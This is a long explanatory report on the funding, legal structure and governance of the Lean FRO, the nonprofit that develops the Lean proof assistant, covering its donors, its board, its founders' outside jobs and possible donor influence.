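# Who Funds and Governs the Lean FRO

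## What is the Lean FRO, and how does it belong to Convergent Research?

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. People write proofs in it, and a computer checks each step. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Since July 2023, the Lean FRO, which he founded with Sebastian Ullrich, has been responsible for developing it. An FRO, or focused research organization, is a nonprofit team run like a start-up that works on one technical bottleneck for a fixed term. The Lean FRO has a five-year term and belongs to Convergent Research, a US charity created in 2021 to set up FROs.

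A Lean user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. The program then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and the theorems it has already accepted, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A theorem that passes can be used in later proofs. Mathematicians have collected many such theorems in Mathlib, a community-built library that is separate from the Lean FRO. A theorem can also be a claim about software, such as that a login system never admits someone its rules exclude.

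Mathematicians were the first large group of users. Between December 2020 and July 2021, a team of them used Lean to check a proof by the Fields medalist Peter Scholze, who had described it as "a thick jungle". Companies then began using Lean too. According to the timeline on the Lean FRO's *About* page, Amazon Web Services released Lean proofs about Cedar, its language for access rules, in April 2024, and by June 2025 it was running a Lean-verified privacy library in one of its data products. AI laboratories want Lean because language models can write proofs that look right but aren't, and Lean lets them catch such errors without an expert reader. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

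### Why a free tool is hard to pay for

All of these users get Lean for free, and much of the work it needs is too routine to publish. Ullrich's 2023 slides, *The Lean Focused Research Organization*, list the team's first goals, which were to fix confusing error-message locations, make caching part of the build, and put out a stable release every month after testing it against other people's Lean code. Better-placed error messages help every user, but work on them doesn't produce the papers that academic careers depend on.

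The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation was one of the Lean FRO's first donors. Its grant record, *Convergent Research*, says it backed an FRO because Lean still needed hard work on automation, scalability and usability, and the foundation had learned years earlier that academic structures and incentives are poorly suited to such work. Convergent Research's *Get involved* page gives a more practical reason, which is that a university laboratory struggles to hire many engineers at industry wages.

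Venture capital is a poor fit for developing Lean itself, because investors need a company to capture some of the value it creates, and a team that gives its product away captures very little. Investors do fund companies that build on Lean, such as Pramaana Labs, which does formal verification with Lean and raised $27 million from Khosla Ventures in June 2026. But each of these companies benefits from improvements to Lean no matter who pays for them, so each has some reason to wait for someone else to pay. Philanthropists paid first, and companies that depend on Lean began to contribute in 2026.

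### What makes an organization an FRO

The FRO model came out of brain research. Winn recounts in *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation* that Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at MIT, developed it with a group that included Andrew Payne and Sam Rodriques, two doctoral students in Ed Boyden's laboratory. Most of the group were trying to map the brain, which was too large a job for one laboratory and too far from a product for a company. According to MIT, an essay by Rodriques and Marblestone then helped attract philanthropic money, which Marblestone used to launch Convergent Research with Tom Kalil and Anastasia Gamick. The first FROs, in 2021, were E11 Bio, which builds tools for mapping the brain, and Cultivarium, which makes little-used microbes easier to work with. Mathematics came later. Marblestone told Winn that nobody would expect the subject to have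 a large technological bottleneck, but that "we found a software engineering bottleneck" even there.

An FRO has one goal, a full-time team with a chief executive, and an end date. Academic laboratories reward individual scientists for papers and grants, and trainees do much of the work. A start-up can have the same kind of team as an FRO, but its investors expect a product it can sell. National laboratories and other large permanent institutes can take on big projects, but Convergent's staff argue that these institutes respond slowly and that a team with a good idea may be unable to get the bureaucracy to act. Programmes in the style of ARPA, the US government's advanced research agencies, coordinate teams at several existing institutions, while an FRO puts everybody in one new organization.

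These arguments come from people who promote the model, but they also acknowledge its limits. Convergent advises founders to use a laboratory or a start-up wherever either would do, because FROs take a lot of work to finance and run. Its answer to recruits who worry about a job that lasts about five years is that, if the FRO succeeds, its staff will be the leading experts in the field it opened up.

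The fixed term is an awkward fit for Lean because a programming language needs people to maintain it for as long as anyone uses it, unlike a dataset, which a team can publish before disbanding. That is why the Sloan Foundation's record already mentions a plan to spin out a nonprofit Lean foundation.

### What Convergent Research does, and what it has

Convergent is a US charity with 501(c)(3) status, so donors can deduct their gifts. It relies on donors to pay for FROs rather than using a fund of its own. Its staff look for bottlenecks in a field, screen proposals from scientists, and check whether any donor in their network is interested. If one is, they help the founders write a long technical proposal with milestones and a plan for passing on the results. Outside experts review the proposal. An anchor donor for a new FRO should expect to give $10 million or more. Others can join from $1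 million and may make their money conditional on progress.

Convergent Research continues to help its FROs after launch, promising "ongoing critical operations and governance support" on its *About us* page. For the Lean FRO, this includes a board seat for Marblestone, Convergent's chief executive. Convergent also employs a head of legal for FROs, who works on their launches, legal structure, governance and transitions, according to its *David Lansky* page.

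By its own account Convergent has secured almost $400 million since 2021 from more than 30 individuals and institutions, for almost a dozen FROs. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Convergent Research Inc* give a smaller total, because they stop at the end of 2024:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $11.3 million | $6.5 million | $4.8 million |
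| 2023 | $100.2 million | $30.2 million | $74.6 million |
| 2024 | $72.4 million | $47.5 million | $96.1 million |

Revenue over the three years was about $184 million. Gifts since 2024 and multi-year pledges could account for much of the remaining $200 million or so, but Convergent has not published a reconciliation.

At the end of 2023, donors had restricted the use of $66.3 million of Convergent Research's $74.6 million in net assets, or 89%, according to Intellispect's *Convergent Research Inc*, a summary of that year's return. Restrictions of this kind usually come with gifts for a named piece of work, and the recipient may not spend the money on anything else. Most of the net assets are therefore not a reserve for the Lean FRO, which could not, for example, use money given for brain mapping to develop its proof assistant.

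### A company under a charity

The Lean FRO is its own legal entity. The North Carolina Secretary of State's business register lists Lean FRO, LLC as an active Delaware limited liability company with its main office in Seattle, and separately lists Convergent Research, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit corporation based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The register does not list the LLC's owner, but it is very probably Convergent, which calls its FROs "subsidiary" organizations. The Lean FRO also describes itself as a nonprofit "under Convergent Research".

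An LLC can be a nonprofit when a charity is its only owner. The IRS normally treats such a company as part of the charity, which reports the company's income and spending on its own return. Convergent's filings fit this pattern. Its 2024 return lists the chief executives of two other FROs, Cultivarium and EVE Bio, among Convergent's own key employees, with no pay from any related organization. If the Lean FRO were a separate organization funded by Convergent, Convergent's grants should include one to it, but Grantable's *Convergent Research Inc* profile lists only three for 2024, all to universities and totaling about $219,000.

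Convergent also receives money on the Lean FRO's behalf. The Sloan Foundation made its 2023 grant for Lean to Convergent Research, with Marblestone as the investigator, and Convergent's invitation to donors describes gifts to Convergent that support a particular FRO. The totals in the table therefore cover the Lean FRO and all its sister organizations together, so readers can't work out Lean's budget from them.

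De Moura and Ullrich's team announced the Lean FRO on 25 July 2023 in its *Mission* (2023), with a "5-year mission" to make Lean self-sustaining. The Lean FRO counts August 2025 as the start of its third year, so its operations date from August 2023. It published its roadmap for year four in August 2026. Five years from either the announcement or the start of operations gives an estimated end date of July or August 2028, about 20 months from December 2026.

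The North Carolina register gives a later formation date for the LLC, 9 November 2023, but this is probably the day the company registered in that state. The register also gives 22 June 2023 as Convergent's formation date, although Convergent had already operated as a charity for part of 2022.

### Schmidt money

Convergent grew out of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Marblestone was an "innovation fellow" there when he proposed the new organizations. In a Fast Company article, *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, Peters described Convergent as "spun out of Schmidt Futures". The Sloan Foundation's staff wrote that Schmidt Futures provided Convergent's core funding and backing.

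Tax filings show how close the two were. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022) lists Convergent as one of the fund's own charitable activities for 2021, at a cost of $1,017,612. The fund, which shared an address with Schmidt Futures, also paid Marblestone and Gamick that year as chief executive and chief operating officer of "CRLLC", presumably Convergent Research LLC. Kalil, who now chairs Convergent's board, was the fund's chief innovation officer in 2018, according to ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*.

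Convergent got its own tax exemption in 2022. On December 31 of that year, the fund gave it $8.2 million in cash and an LLC interest worth $964,687, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*. The LLC was probably CRLLC, in which case the gift completed the handover. Together, the cash and the LLC interest equal about 81% of the contributions Convergent reported for 2022.

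That share then fell quickly as other donors arrived. Granted AI's *Convergent Research Inc* profile has a Schmidt grant of $15.8 million for 2023, about 16% of that year's contributions, and one of $8 million for 2024, about 11%. (The 2024 grant is on the list twice. The 2022 gift is too, so this looks like a duplicate, but if the fund really made two payments the share for 2024 was nearer 23%.)

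None of these grants mentions Lean. The fund gave the 2023 money to support Convergent "and its focused research organizations", and the 2024 money for "scientific focused research". The Lean FRO acknowledges support from Alex Gerko, the Sloan Foundation, the Richard Merkin Foundation, Simons Foundation International and Convergent Research, but not from either of the Schmidts. This is decent evidence against a direct Schmidt grant up to 2024, but weaker evidence for 2025 and 2026, which the grant records do not cover.

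Even so, some Schmidt money has probably helped the Lean FRO. The 2023 grant was for Convergent's FROs in general, and the Lean FRO became one of them that July. Convergent says it does not fund FROs directly, yet the Lean FRO thanks it as a funder or supporter. The most likely explanation is that Convergent contributes staff time, such as legal and administrative work, which Schmidt grants help pay for. Neither organization has disclosed what that support is worth.

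Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, is in a similar position to the Schmidts. Convergent Research thanks him as a funder without giving an amount or purpose, and the Lean FRO does not list him among its funders.

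## Who pays for the Lean FRO, how much, and for what?

Four gifts to the Lean FRO have published amounts, totaling about $12.3 million. Amazon's July 2026 gift has no published amount, but both Amazon and the Lean FRO call it the largest in the FRO's history. Two earlier gifts were $5 million each, so Amazon's was probably more than $5 million, which would bring the total above $17 million.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
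| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simons Foundation International | 2023 | $5 million | Setting up the Lean FRO |
| Simons Foundation | Probably 2023 | Undisclosed | "Related support" |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | 2023 | $1,967,868 | Developing open-source proof-assistant software |
| Richard Merkin or his foundation | Undisclosed, probably early | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Alex Gerko | July 2025 | $5 million | A three-year programme on user experience |
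| Harmonic | February 2026 | $300,000 | The Lean FRO's general mission |
| Amazon | July 2026 | Undisclosed, more than $5 million (estimate) | Making proof accessible to software developers |
| XTX Markets | September 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The table leaves out Convergent Research's own contribution, which is probably staff time, and Gerko's separate $5 million for Mathlib.

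### The founding donors

In the fall of 2021, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a center focused on Lean and directed by Jeremy Avigad. A week later, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Convergent Research asked de Moura and Ullrich whether they would like to turn Lean into a new type of nonprofit. The Lean FRO launched almost two years later.

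The launch money included $5 million from Simons Foundation International and what the Simons Foundation calls "related support" of its own. Both organisations are part of the philanthropy of Jim Simons, a mathematician who made a fortune in hedge funds, and his wife Marilyn. The Simons Foundation runs grant programmes in mathematics and other sciences. Simons Foundation International is a separate organisation. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Simons Foundation*, it gives research institutes in the US and abroad hundreds of millions of dollars in general operating support, which recipients can spend on whatever they need most. If the Lean gift followed that pattern, de Moura's team could use it for any part of Lean, but neither side has published the terms.

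The Lean FRO's own documents do not always distinguish between the two Simons bodies. On its *About* page, the Lean FRO thanks Simons Foundation International, while de Moura (2026) thanked the Simons Foundation in *The State of Lean*, his slides for a community meeting. Both credits are probably right, since both bodies contributed, but the $5 million is the only contribution from either whose amount is public.

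In an essay in the Simons Foundation's (2026) annual report for 2025, Marilyn Simons wrote that AI is already changing how mathematicians develop their ideas and proofs. She described Lean as a source of "rigorous machine-verified structure" for testing theorems. She wrote this about three years after the gift, when AI systems were much better at mathematics than in 2023, so the essay is better evidence of why the foundation cares about Lean today than of why Simons money first went to it.

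The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave Convergent Research $1,967,868 in 2023 to make mathematics "more reliable, searchable, understandable, and accessible" through open-source proof-assistant software. The foundation argued at the time that mathematicians do not write out every detail of a proof, and that readers normally accept one because they believe an expert could fill in the gaps. This works less well as proofs get longer, and the foundation noted that even famous mathematicians sometimes admit they are not sure whether their own argument is right. Proof assistants address this problem by requiring someone to fill in the gaps.

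Sloan's second reason was teaching. Lean responds to each step students try, so it can help them learn to construct proofs when no skilled teacher is available. The foundation also expected the team to include product, project and community managers alongside its engineers and mathematicians, so it was paying for an organization that could support users as well as write code.

Richard Merkin is the least documented of the early donors. He is a physician who founded and runs the Heritage Provider Network, a US health-care company, and he is a trustee of Caltech. His name appears beside those of Simons and Sloan on de Moura's slides, which suggests an early gift, but the date, the amount and his reasons are undisclosed. It is also unclear whether he or his foundation gave the money, because de Moura credits "Richard Merkin" while Convergent Research credits the Richard Merkin Foundation. Another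 gift from him created Caltech's *Merkin Center for Pure and Applied Mathematics*.

The disclosed founding money is therefore just under $7 million, less than the $10 million or more that Convergent now expects from an anchor donor alone. Either Merkin and the Simons Foundation gave several million dollars between them, or the Lean FRO started without enough money for all five years. The second is quite plausible, because the next big gift arrived two years into the term.

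### Gerko's $10 million

In July 2025, Alex Gerko gave $10 million, half to the Lean FRO and half to Mathlib. Gerko is the founder and chief executive of XTX Markets, a trading firm that uses machine learning to forecast prices and trades more than $250 billion a day. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* describes the gift as coming from Gerko rather than from his firm.

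The Lean FRO's $5 million is for making Lean easier to use. Most mathematicians write in a mix of ordinary language and symbols, and they have to learn a strict formal language before Lean can check their work. Renaissance Philanthropy said the money would pay for "natural language capabilities" and a better interface between formal and informal mathematics.

By January 2026 this had become a three-year programme called Next-Gen UX (short for user experience), with a team of one principal engineer and four senior engineers. De Moura's plans for it were fairly concrete:

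- a version of Lean that runs in a web browser with nothing to install, where several people can work on a project at once
- tools for writing papers and textbooks that mix prose with Lean code, built on Verso, a Lean authoring tool that dates from January 2024
- "blueprints" that connect the informal statement of a theorem to its formal version in the same file
- a successor to the editor behind the *Natural Number Game*, in which beginners learn Lean by proving facts about arithmetic
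- a graphical installer, and an automatic formatter that tidies up code

The list includes less about AI that understands ordinary language than a reader of the 2025 announcement might expect. Most of it concerns documents that people write and read, with the formal proof attached. However, Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) described the new interface as "AI-powered" in an announcement about another fund, so AI features may come later in the three years.

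The $5 million gift appears to be restricted to this programme. The agreement is not public, but the donor's announcement and de Moura's slides both tie the money to it. If so, the Lean FRO has to use other money to pay for Lean's compiler, its automated proof search and its kernel, the small program that does the final check on whether a proof is correct. An easier tool may still bring in more users, who would then have a reason to support that other work.

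The announcement quotes Marblestone of Convergent and Tom Kalil, the chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, but not Gerko, so his reasons have to be inferred from his other giving. XTX has committed more than £350 million to charities and nonprofits since 2020, focusing on mathematics education and research. XTX Markets' *News* page lists £26 million for pure mathematics at UK universities and $40 million for a fund that supports young mathematicians and scientists. The gift to Lean fits this pattern well. It also fits the firm's business, which depends on machine learning and employs researchers trained in pure mathematics, although XTX has not given that as a reason for the gift.

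Gerko may have given before, since de Moura's slides list him under "existing support" as well as under the new funding. But the "existing support" list may simply have covered every funder, and no earlier gift has a published amount.

### Why the Mathlib half went to Renaissance Philanthropy

Mathlib has a different problem from the Lean FRO. As more people contribute proofs, reviewing becomes the bottleneck. Lean can check that a proof is correct, but reviewers decide what goes into the library, and most of them have been volunteers. They have to judge whether a definition is the most useful one and whether a new theorem duplicates something already there.

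Gerko's other $5 million went to creating the Mathlib Initiative, which officially launched in September 2025. It hires professional reviewers and builds tools to speed up reviewing. The money is also meant to broaden the mathematics the library covers and add definitions that programmers can use.

Renaissance Philanthropy, a US nonprofit that runs funds and programmes for donors, agreed to incubate the initiative, which needed an organization to employ its paid reviewers. It has not explained why the initiative went there instead of to the Lean FRO, but there are two likely reasons. Renaissance Philanthropy already had a working relationship with Gerko's firm, XTX, the founding donor of its AI for Math Fund grant programme. The arrangement also kept the library independent of the team that develops the language. If the Lean FRO had hired the reviewers, one organization with a fixed end date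 would have employed both Lean's developers and the people who approve additions to its main library.

The Lean FRO received only half of the "$10 million for Lean" reported in headlines, because the other half was for Mathlib. The two projects still depend on each other. Mathlib is the largest test of whether a new version of Lean works, and a faster Lean makes Mathlib easier to maintain.

### What $5 million buys

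The Next-Gen UX programme offers the best public clue to what Lean's development costs, because it is the only gift for which the amount, the duration and the size of the team are all known. If the $5 million pays for that team alone, and five people work on it for the full three years, the cost is:

$5,000,000 ÷ 3 years ÷ 5 people ≈ $333,000 per person per year.

This is an estimate of what it costs to employ an engineer. Salaries would be lower, because the estimate also covers payroll taxes, insurance, equipment and a share of administration.

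The $333,000 estimate could be too high or too low. A browser version of Lean needs servers, and if the gift pays for those, each person costs less. The team was still "ramping up" in January 2026, six months after the announcement. If the three years began in July 2025 and the team averages only four people over that period, each person costs about $417,000. Other donors may also add to the team's budget, which would raise the true cost further.

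At $333,000 per person per year, the $12.3 million of disclosed gifts would pay for about 37 person-years of work, or about seven people for five years. A larger team would need money from the undisclosed gifts, or engineers whom someone else pays.

### Companies begin to pay

Harmonic, the first company to announce a donation, gave $300,000 in February 2026. By the estimate above, that pays for just under 11 months of one engineer's time. Harmonic launched in 2024 as the first start-up based on Lean, and its model, Aristotle, writes mathematical arguments and uses Lean to verify them.

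Harmonic says it donated because it depends on Lean. *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* describes Lean's verification system as "the backbone of our mission" (MSI is the company's term for "mathematical superintelligence"). Without Lean, or something like it, Harmonic could not promise customers that Aristotle's answers are free of hallucinations. The company set few conditions in public. It said it wanted to widen access for students, developers and educators and to help the Lean FRO become sustainable in the long term. The word "inaugural" and the mention of a partnership suggest that more donations may follow, but Harmonic has not committed to an amount.

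Amazon's gift came in July 2026 and is much larger. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reported on a blog post in which Byron Cook and Shawn Bice, vice presidents at Amazon Web Services, announced "substantial, long-term financial support". They did not give the amount or the number of years. De Moura also works at Amazon Web Services.

Gerko gave the Lean FRO $5 million in 2025, and Simons Foundation International gave it $5 million at the start. If the Lean FRO counts either gift as one donation rather than a series of smaller ones, Amazon's donation must be worth more than $5 million to be the largest single donation, as claimed. It could be worth far more, especially if Merkin's undisclosed gift was large.

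A gift of just over $5 million would pay for about 15 engineers for one year, or about three at a time if Amazon spreads it over five years.

Amazon supports the Lean FRO mainly because of AI agents. Cook and Bice argue that as agents start to move money, approve claims and run infrastructure, ordinary testing is no longer good enough, because it covers only the cases the testers thought of. A proof covers every case, provided it proves the right property. Amazon sells Bedrock AgentCore, a service that lets customers set limits on what their agents may do. Amazon uses Lean-based verification to prove that the language for writing those limits works correctly.

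The company also uses Lean on its own systems. One scientist there used a language model together with Lean to prove the correctness of the protocol that Aurora, an Amazon database, uses to repair damaged segments of data. Cook and Bice said this took a fraction of the time manual work would have taken. When Computer Weekly asked for figures, de Moura gave none for Aurora, but said that before AI, verifying a protocol that complex could take ten times as much effort as writing it. The size of the saving is therefore uncertain, but a company with many such protocols has a clear reason to pay for improvements to Lean.

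Amazon could have developed Lean internally instead. Cook and Bice gave two reasons for keeping it in a nonprofit:

- **Trust.** Customers, auditors and regulators can inspect an open tool for themselves, and a proof is more convincing when the company that benefits from it doesn't control the checker.
- **Shared work.** Every library or tool that outsiders build for Lean makes Amazon's next project easier.

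The second reason partly addresses the worry that each company will wait for others to pay, because Amazon expects to get back more than it puts in even though its competitors benefit too. That reasoning works best for a very large user and may not persuade a start-up with a few million dollars in the bank.

### The newest gift and the smallest foundation

In September 2026, XTX Markets announced "additional support for Lean FRO", according to Lean's home page. The 2025 money came from the firm's founder, Gerko, so this may be the firm's first gift to the Lean FRO in its own name. The amount, duration and purpose are undisclosed, so the money may extend the user-experience programme or pay for something else.

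The Beneficial AI Foundation, a small US foundation that aims to prevent harm from AI, also appears to have given to Lean, but the date and amount are undisclosed. It was probably not a major donor before 2025. Grantable's *Beneficial Ai Foundation* profile lists two grants in 2024, worth $360,000 in total, and assets of $721,000.

### Money for Lean that the Lean FRO does not get

Several larger sums support work involving Lean but don't fund the Lean FRO. The biggest is the AI for Math Fund, to which XTX has now committed $31.5 million. Its first round paid for 29 projects at universities and research institutions, and by de Moura's count 14 of them feature Lean. Some connect Lean to other mathematical software, such as the algebra system Macaulay2. Grants in the latest round range from $100,000 to $1 million over one to two years. Kalil said in Markets Media's *XTX Markets is Founding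 Donor of AI for Math Fund* that combining AI with mathematics could improve the reasoning of AI systems and help them write verifiable code. These projects make Lean more useful and give its developers more users to support, but they don't pay for those developers.

In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026), together with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the effort will fund mathematicians who evaluate research produced by AI, and the total includes resources as well as cash. There is no public sign that any of it will go to the Lean FRO.

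The Lean FRO's *About* page doesn't list OpenAI or Anthropic as funders, though both publish results with Lean proofs. This is only weak evidence that they have given nothing, because the page also omits Harmonic and Amazon.

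## Who runs the Lean FRO, and who can influence it?

Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO and still lead it. Both also work for companies that build on Lean. De Moura is at Amazon Web Services (AWS), part of the FRO's largest donor, and Ullrich joined a start-up called &Truth in October 2026. Both men are open about their second jobs, and there is no public evidence that either has favoured his other employer. But the FRO has not published any rules for handling such conflicts of interest.

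### The people in charge

De Moura is Chief Architect. Before Lean, he was the main architect of Z3, an automated theorem prover. He left Microsoft Research for AWS in 2023. According to Convergent Research's *Leonardo de Moura*, a short biography, he serves the FRO "in his spare time". That probably understates how much of his week goes to Lean, because AWS uses Lean heavily and he speaks for the company about it. By October 2026 he had become a vice president and distinguished scientist there, according to Lorica (2026), who interviewed him in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

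Ullrich is Head of Engineering. He has worked on Lean since 2015 and wrote his doctoral thesis on part of Lean 4, the current version. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca, a programming-languages researcher, calls him Lean's "second-in-command". The Lean FRO's *About* page lists only these two leaders and no chief executive, although an FRO normally has one.

It is unclear who runs operations. The Org's *Lean FRO*, an undated directory entry, lists Corinna Calhoun as chief operating officer, and she was at the FRO in 2024. But a 2025 slide by Breitner, a team member, names 22 people, including both founders but not Calhoun. She may have left by then, or the slide may cover only technical staff. There is no newer public record of her role or of a successor.

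Chris Hsu is a co-founder, co-chief executive and executive chairman of &Truth, the company that Ullrich joined. The FRO's site lists no role for him at the FRO, but he is easy to mistake for one of its leaders because the site's timeline includes an interview he gave to the International Business Times in August 2026.

### The board and its advisers

The FRO set up a board of directors and a strategic advisory board in its first year. The most recent public list from the Lean FRO dates from October 2024:

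| Person | Employer on the list | Board of directors | Advisory board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam Marblestone | Convergent Research | Yes | No |
| Jeremy Avigad | Carnegie Mellon University | Yes | No |
| Leonardo de Moura | AWS | Yes | Yes |
| Simone Severini | AWS | No | Yes |
| Lars Bergstrom | Google | No | Yes |
| Alex Kontorovich | Rutgers University | No | Yes |
| Corinna Calhoun | Lean FRO | No | Yes |

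Convergent's biography of de Moura mentions both his board seat and an award that Lean won in June 2025, so he was still a director after that month. No public record shows whether the other board members have changed.

Almost two years before Amazon's gift, AWS employees held one of the three board seats and two of the five advisory seats. There is no public evidence that Amazon gained another seat with the gift, but only a current list of members could rule it out.

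Of the board members, Avigad comes closest to representing Lean's users. He was Lean's first user, and the Lean FRO's *People* page lists him among its past developers. De Moura recalled in The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* that he would have preferred a simpler logic for Lean because it was much easier to implement, but Avigad convinced him that a simpler logic would never attract serious mathematicians, who need to reason about very abstract objects.

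The Lean FRO has said little about what its directors and advisers each decide. In its year-one review, it thanked both for their "vision and guidance". Directors usually approve budgets and appoint senior staff, while advisers usually have no binding vote. Whether that holds here depends on the company's operating agreement, which is private. The agreement would also show whether Convergent, the probable owner, can overrule or replace the directors.

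The FRO has not published bylaws, board minutes, conflict-of-interest rules or donor agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether de Moura took part in the decision to accept Amazon's money, or whether any rule required him to step aside. Publishing a current board list and a short conflict-of-interest policy would take little work and clear up much of this uncertainty.

### What the founders' other jobs could change

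De Moura works in AWS's Automated Reasoning Group. Byron Cook, who founded and leads the group, was one of the two executives who announced Amazon's donation. Cook therefore has influence over de Moura's job at AWS, and de Moura has a large say over Lean, which Cook's group depends on.

The FRO also benefits from this arrangement. It probably doesn't have to pay its most senior person a full salary, and he sees firsthand what a large company needs from Lean. For example, AWS has a compiler for its AI chips, written in half a million lines of Lean. De Moura told The Peterman Post that the main goal there is to use Lean as a programming language, and that the proofs are a bonus.

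Amazon's interests and those of mathematicians could diverge over projects like that compiler. Fonseca argues that Lean needs faster type checking and a much better optimizer, the part of a compiler that makes finished programs run faster. Faster type checking would help everybody, because Lean uses type checking to check proofs. A better optimizer would mostly help people who run large programs written in Lean. Mathematicians might prefer that the same engineers work on documentation.

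But a shift towards software would not prove that Amazon had steered the FRO. De Moura says he started Lean to have "a system that's really good for software verification", because Z3 was good at finding bugs but less good at proving there were none. He began Lean ten years before he joined AWS. The FRO's roadmap for year three, published 11 months before Amazon's gift, already included case studies in software and hardware verification. De Moura's goals overlap so much with Amazon's that outsiders would struggle to spot any undue influence.

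Ullrich's second job raises a different concern. Ullrich (2026) announced on 29 October that he had joined &Truth as Chief Lean Officer "alongside my continued role at the Lean FRO". &Truth is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits to a public purpose. It is building tools on Lean that check code and produce proofs others can inspect. Kim (2026) reported in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the company has raised $70 million without naming its investors.

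&Truth has no published record of donating to the FRO, so the concern is fairness between companies. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* lists &Truth with Harmonic, Theorem and Axiom Math as companies that offer formal verification. Harmonic is an FRO donor, and its managers could reasonably ask whether a competitor will hear about new Lean features first or get the ones it wants sooner.

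The FRO develops Lean in the open, which limits any head start. According to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*, &Truth also plans to release its foundational libraries as open source and says it works with the FRO. But neither organization has published how Ullrich divides his time or whether he recuses himself from FRO decisions that affect &Truth.

His limited time may be the bigger problem. Lean's two most senior developers both now have other demanding jobs, and the FRO's term has less than two years left. That could slow the work even if both men are completely fair.

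### Could donors steer Lean?

Donors already openly steer part of the work. Alex Gerko's gift for user experience supports a team of five, a large share of an organization that had 22 people in 2025. An earmarked gift isn't improper, and the FRO may have proposed the purpose itself. The concern is influence that users can't see, such as a private request or a project the team drops because a donor might not like it.

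The size of the payroll makes donor influence a reasonable worry. Leaving out de Moura, 21 people at the earlier estimate of $333,000 each would cost about $7 million a year, more than either of the two published $5 million gifts. An organization with costs that high has good reason to avoid upsetting its largest donor.

Amazon says it wants Lean to stay outside the company, where others can inspect it and add to it. De Moura told Computer Weekly that an independent nonprofit also keeps Lean's community of contributors growing. Amazon probably won't try to take Lean over, because it would lose outside contributors and some of the trust that makes Lean useful to it.

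They give less reason to rule out gentle pressure on priorities, which could help Amazon without driving anyone away. Cook and his colleague Shawn Bice also refer to "community-governed tools", which overstates the power of Lean's users. Users can comment on the FRO's plans, but no public document gives them a vote on its board.

Lean's open-source licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and release their own version, so no donor can take the existing program away from other users. Mathematicians could continue from a copy if the FRO badly neglected them, but they would need to find and pay developers with the right expertise and persuade everyone else to move. In the last big move, to Lean 4, the community created a repository for the new version of Mathlib in May 2021 and did not finish converting the library until July 2023. Switching to a near-identical copy would be much easier,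 but two rival versions of Lean would still divide the community.

The Lean FRO publishes roadmaps, which make it easier to notice when its priorities change. The first included measurable goals, such as cutting the time needed to compile and check a million lines of Lean. The review a year later reported that monthly active users had risen by 49%, university and other courses by 89%, and packages by 372%. It also reported that the team had responded too slowly to new users' problems, had not finished the reference manual, and could not reliably calculate one of its five measures.

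Users can now compare the year-four roadmap, published a month after Amazon's gift, with the earlier ones to see whether the emphasis has changed, but the roadmaps won't show who asked for any change. The lists of donors are also incomplete. The year-one review acknowledges a donation of undisclosed size from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, but the current *About* page doesn't list Founders Pledge.

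The fourth safeguard is independent proof checking. In January 2026, de Moura said, "Don't trust us. Verify." A user has to trust only Lean's kernel, which is about 8,000 lines of C++. Users can reduce even that trust by exporting a proof and checking it with kernels that other people have written in other languages, since a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in all of them.

Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, the kind of error that can let Lean accept a false proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) links to the postmortem that de Moura published in August. He told Lorica that by October two of the available checkers were themselves verified and a third was coming soon. Since June 2026 users have also had Comparator, which checks that a proof establishes exactly the intended statement using only permitted axioms.

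These tools protect strongly against a false theorem, whether it comes from a mistake or from pressure on the FRO, but only if people run them. Xena advises readers to do some tests before relying on Lean code written by AI. The tools also cover only proofs, and the independent kernels don't check Lean's compiler. In 2024 the developers of AWS's Cedar, quoted by Fonseca, warned that "a bug in the Lean compiler could lead to security issues". A proof checker also can't help a mathematician who thinks the FRO devotes too much time to features for companies.

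### How users take part

Users can discuss the FRO's plans on Zulip, a public chat platform. When the year-three roadmap came out in August 2025, Rothgang (2025) opened a thread about it, titled *Discussion*, and several FRO engineers joined in.

Some users got useful answers. Two people who write Lean in the Neovim editor worried because the roadmap mentioned only VS Code, a more popular editor. Marc Huisinga of the FRO replied that he would keep coordinating changes with the Neovim plug-in's developer, and that the planned code formatter would work in other editors too. Another user asked whether the new authoring tools could produce blueprints. Breitner answered "Yes, absolutely!", and by the following January blueprints were part of the Next-Gen UX plans.

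The FRO did not reply in the thread to other comments. Patrick Massot, a mathematician, suggested building the writing tools on Typst, a newer alternative to the typesetting system LaTeX. Eric Rodriguez was sad that the FRO had again left out a debugger, a tool for finding faults in a running program. A debugger would mostly help programmers, so its omission is weak evidence that companies were not dictating the roadmap in 2025. This evidence does not cover the period after Amazon's gift.

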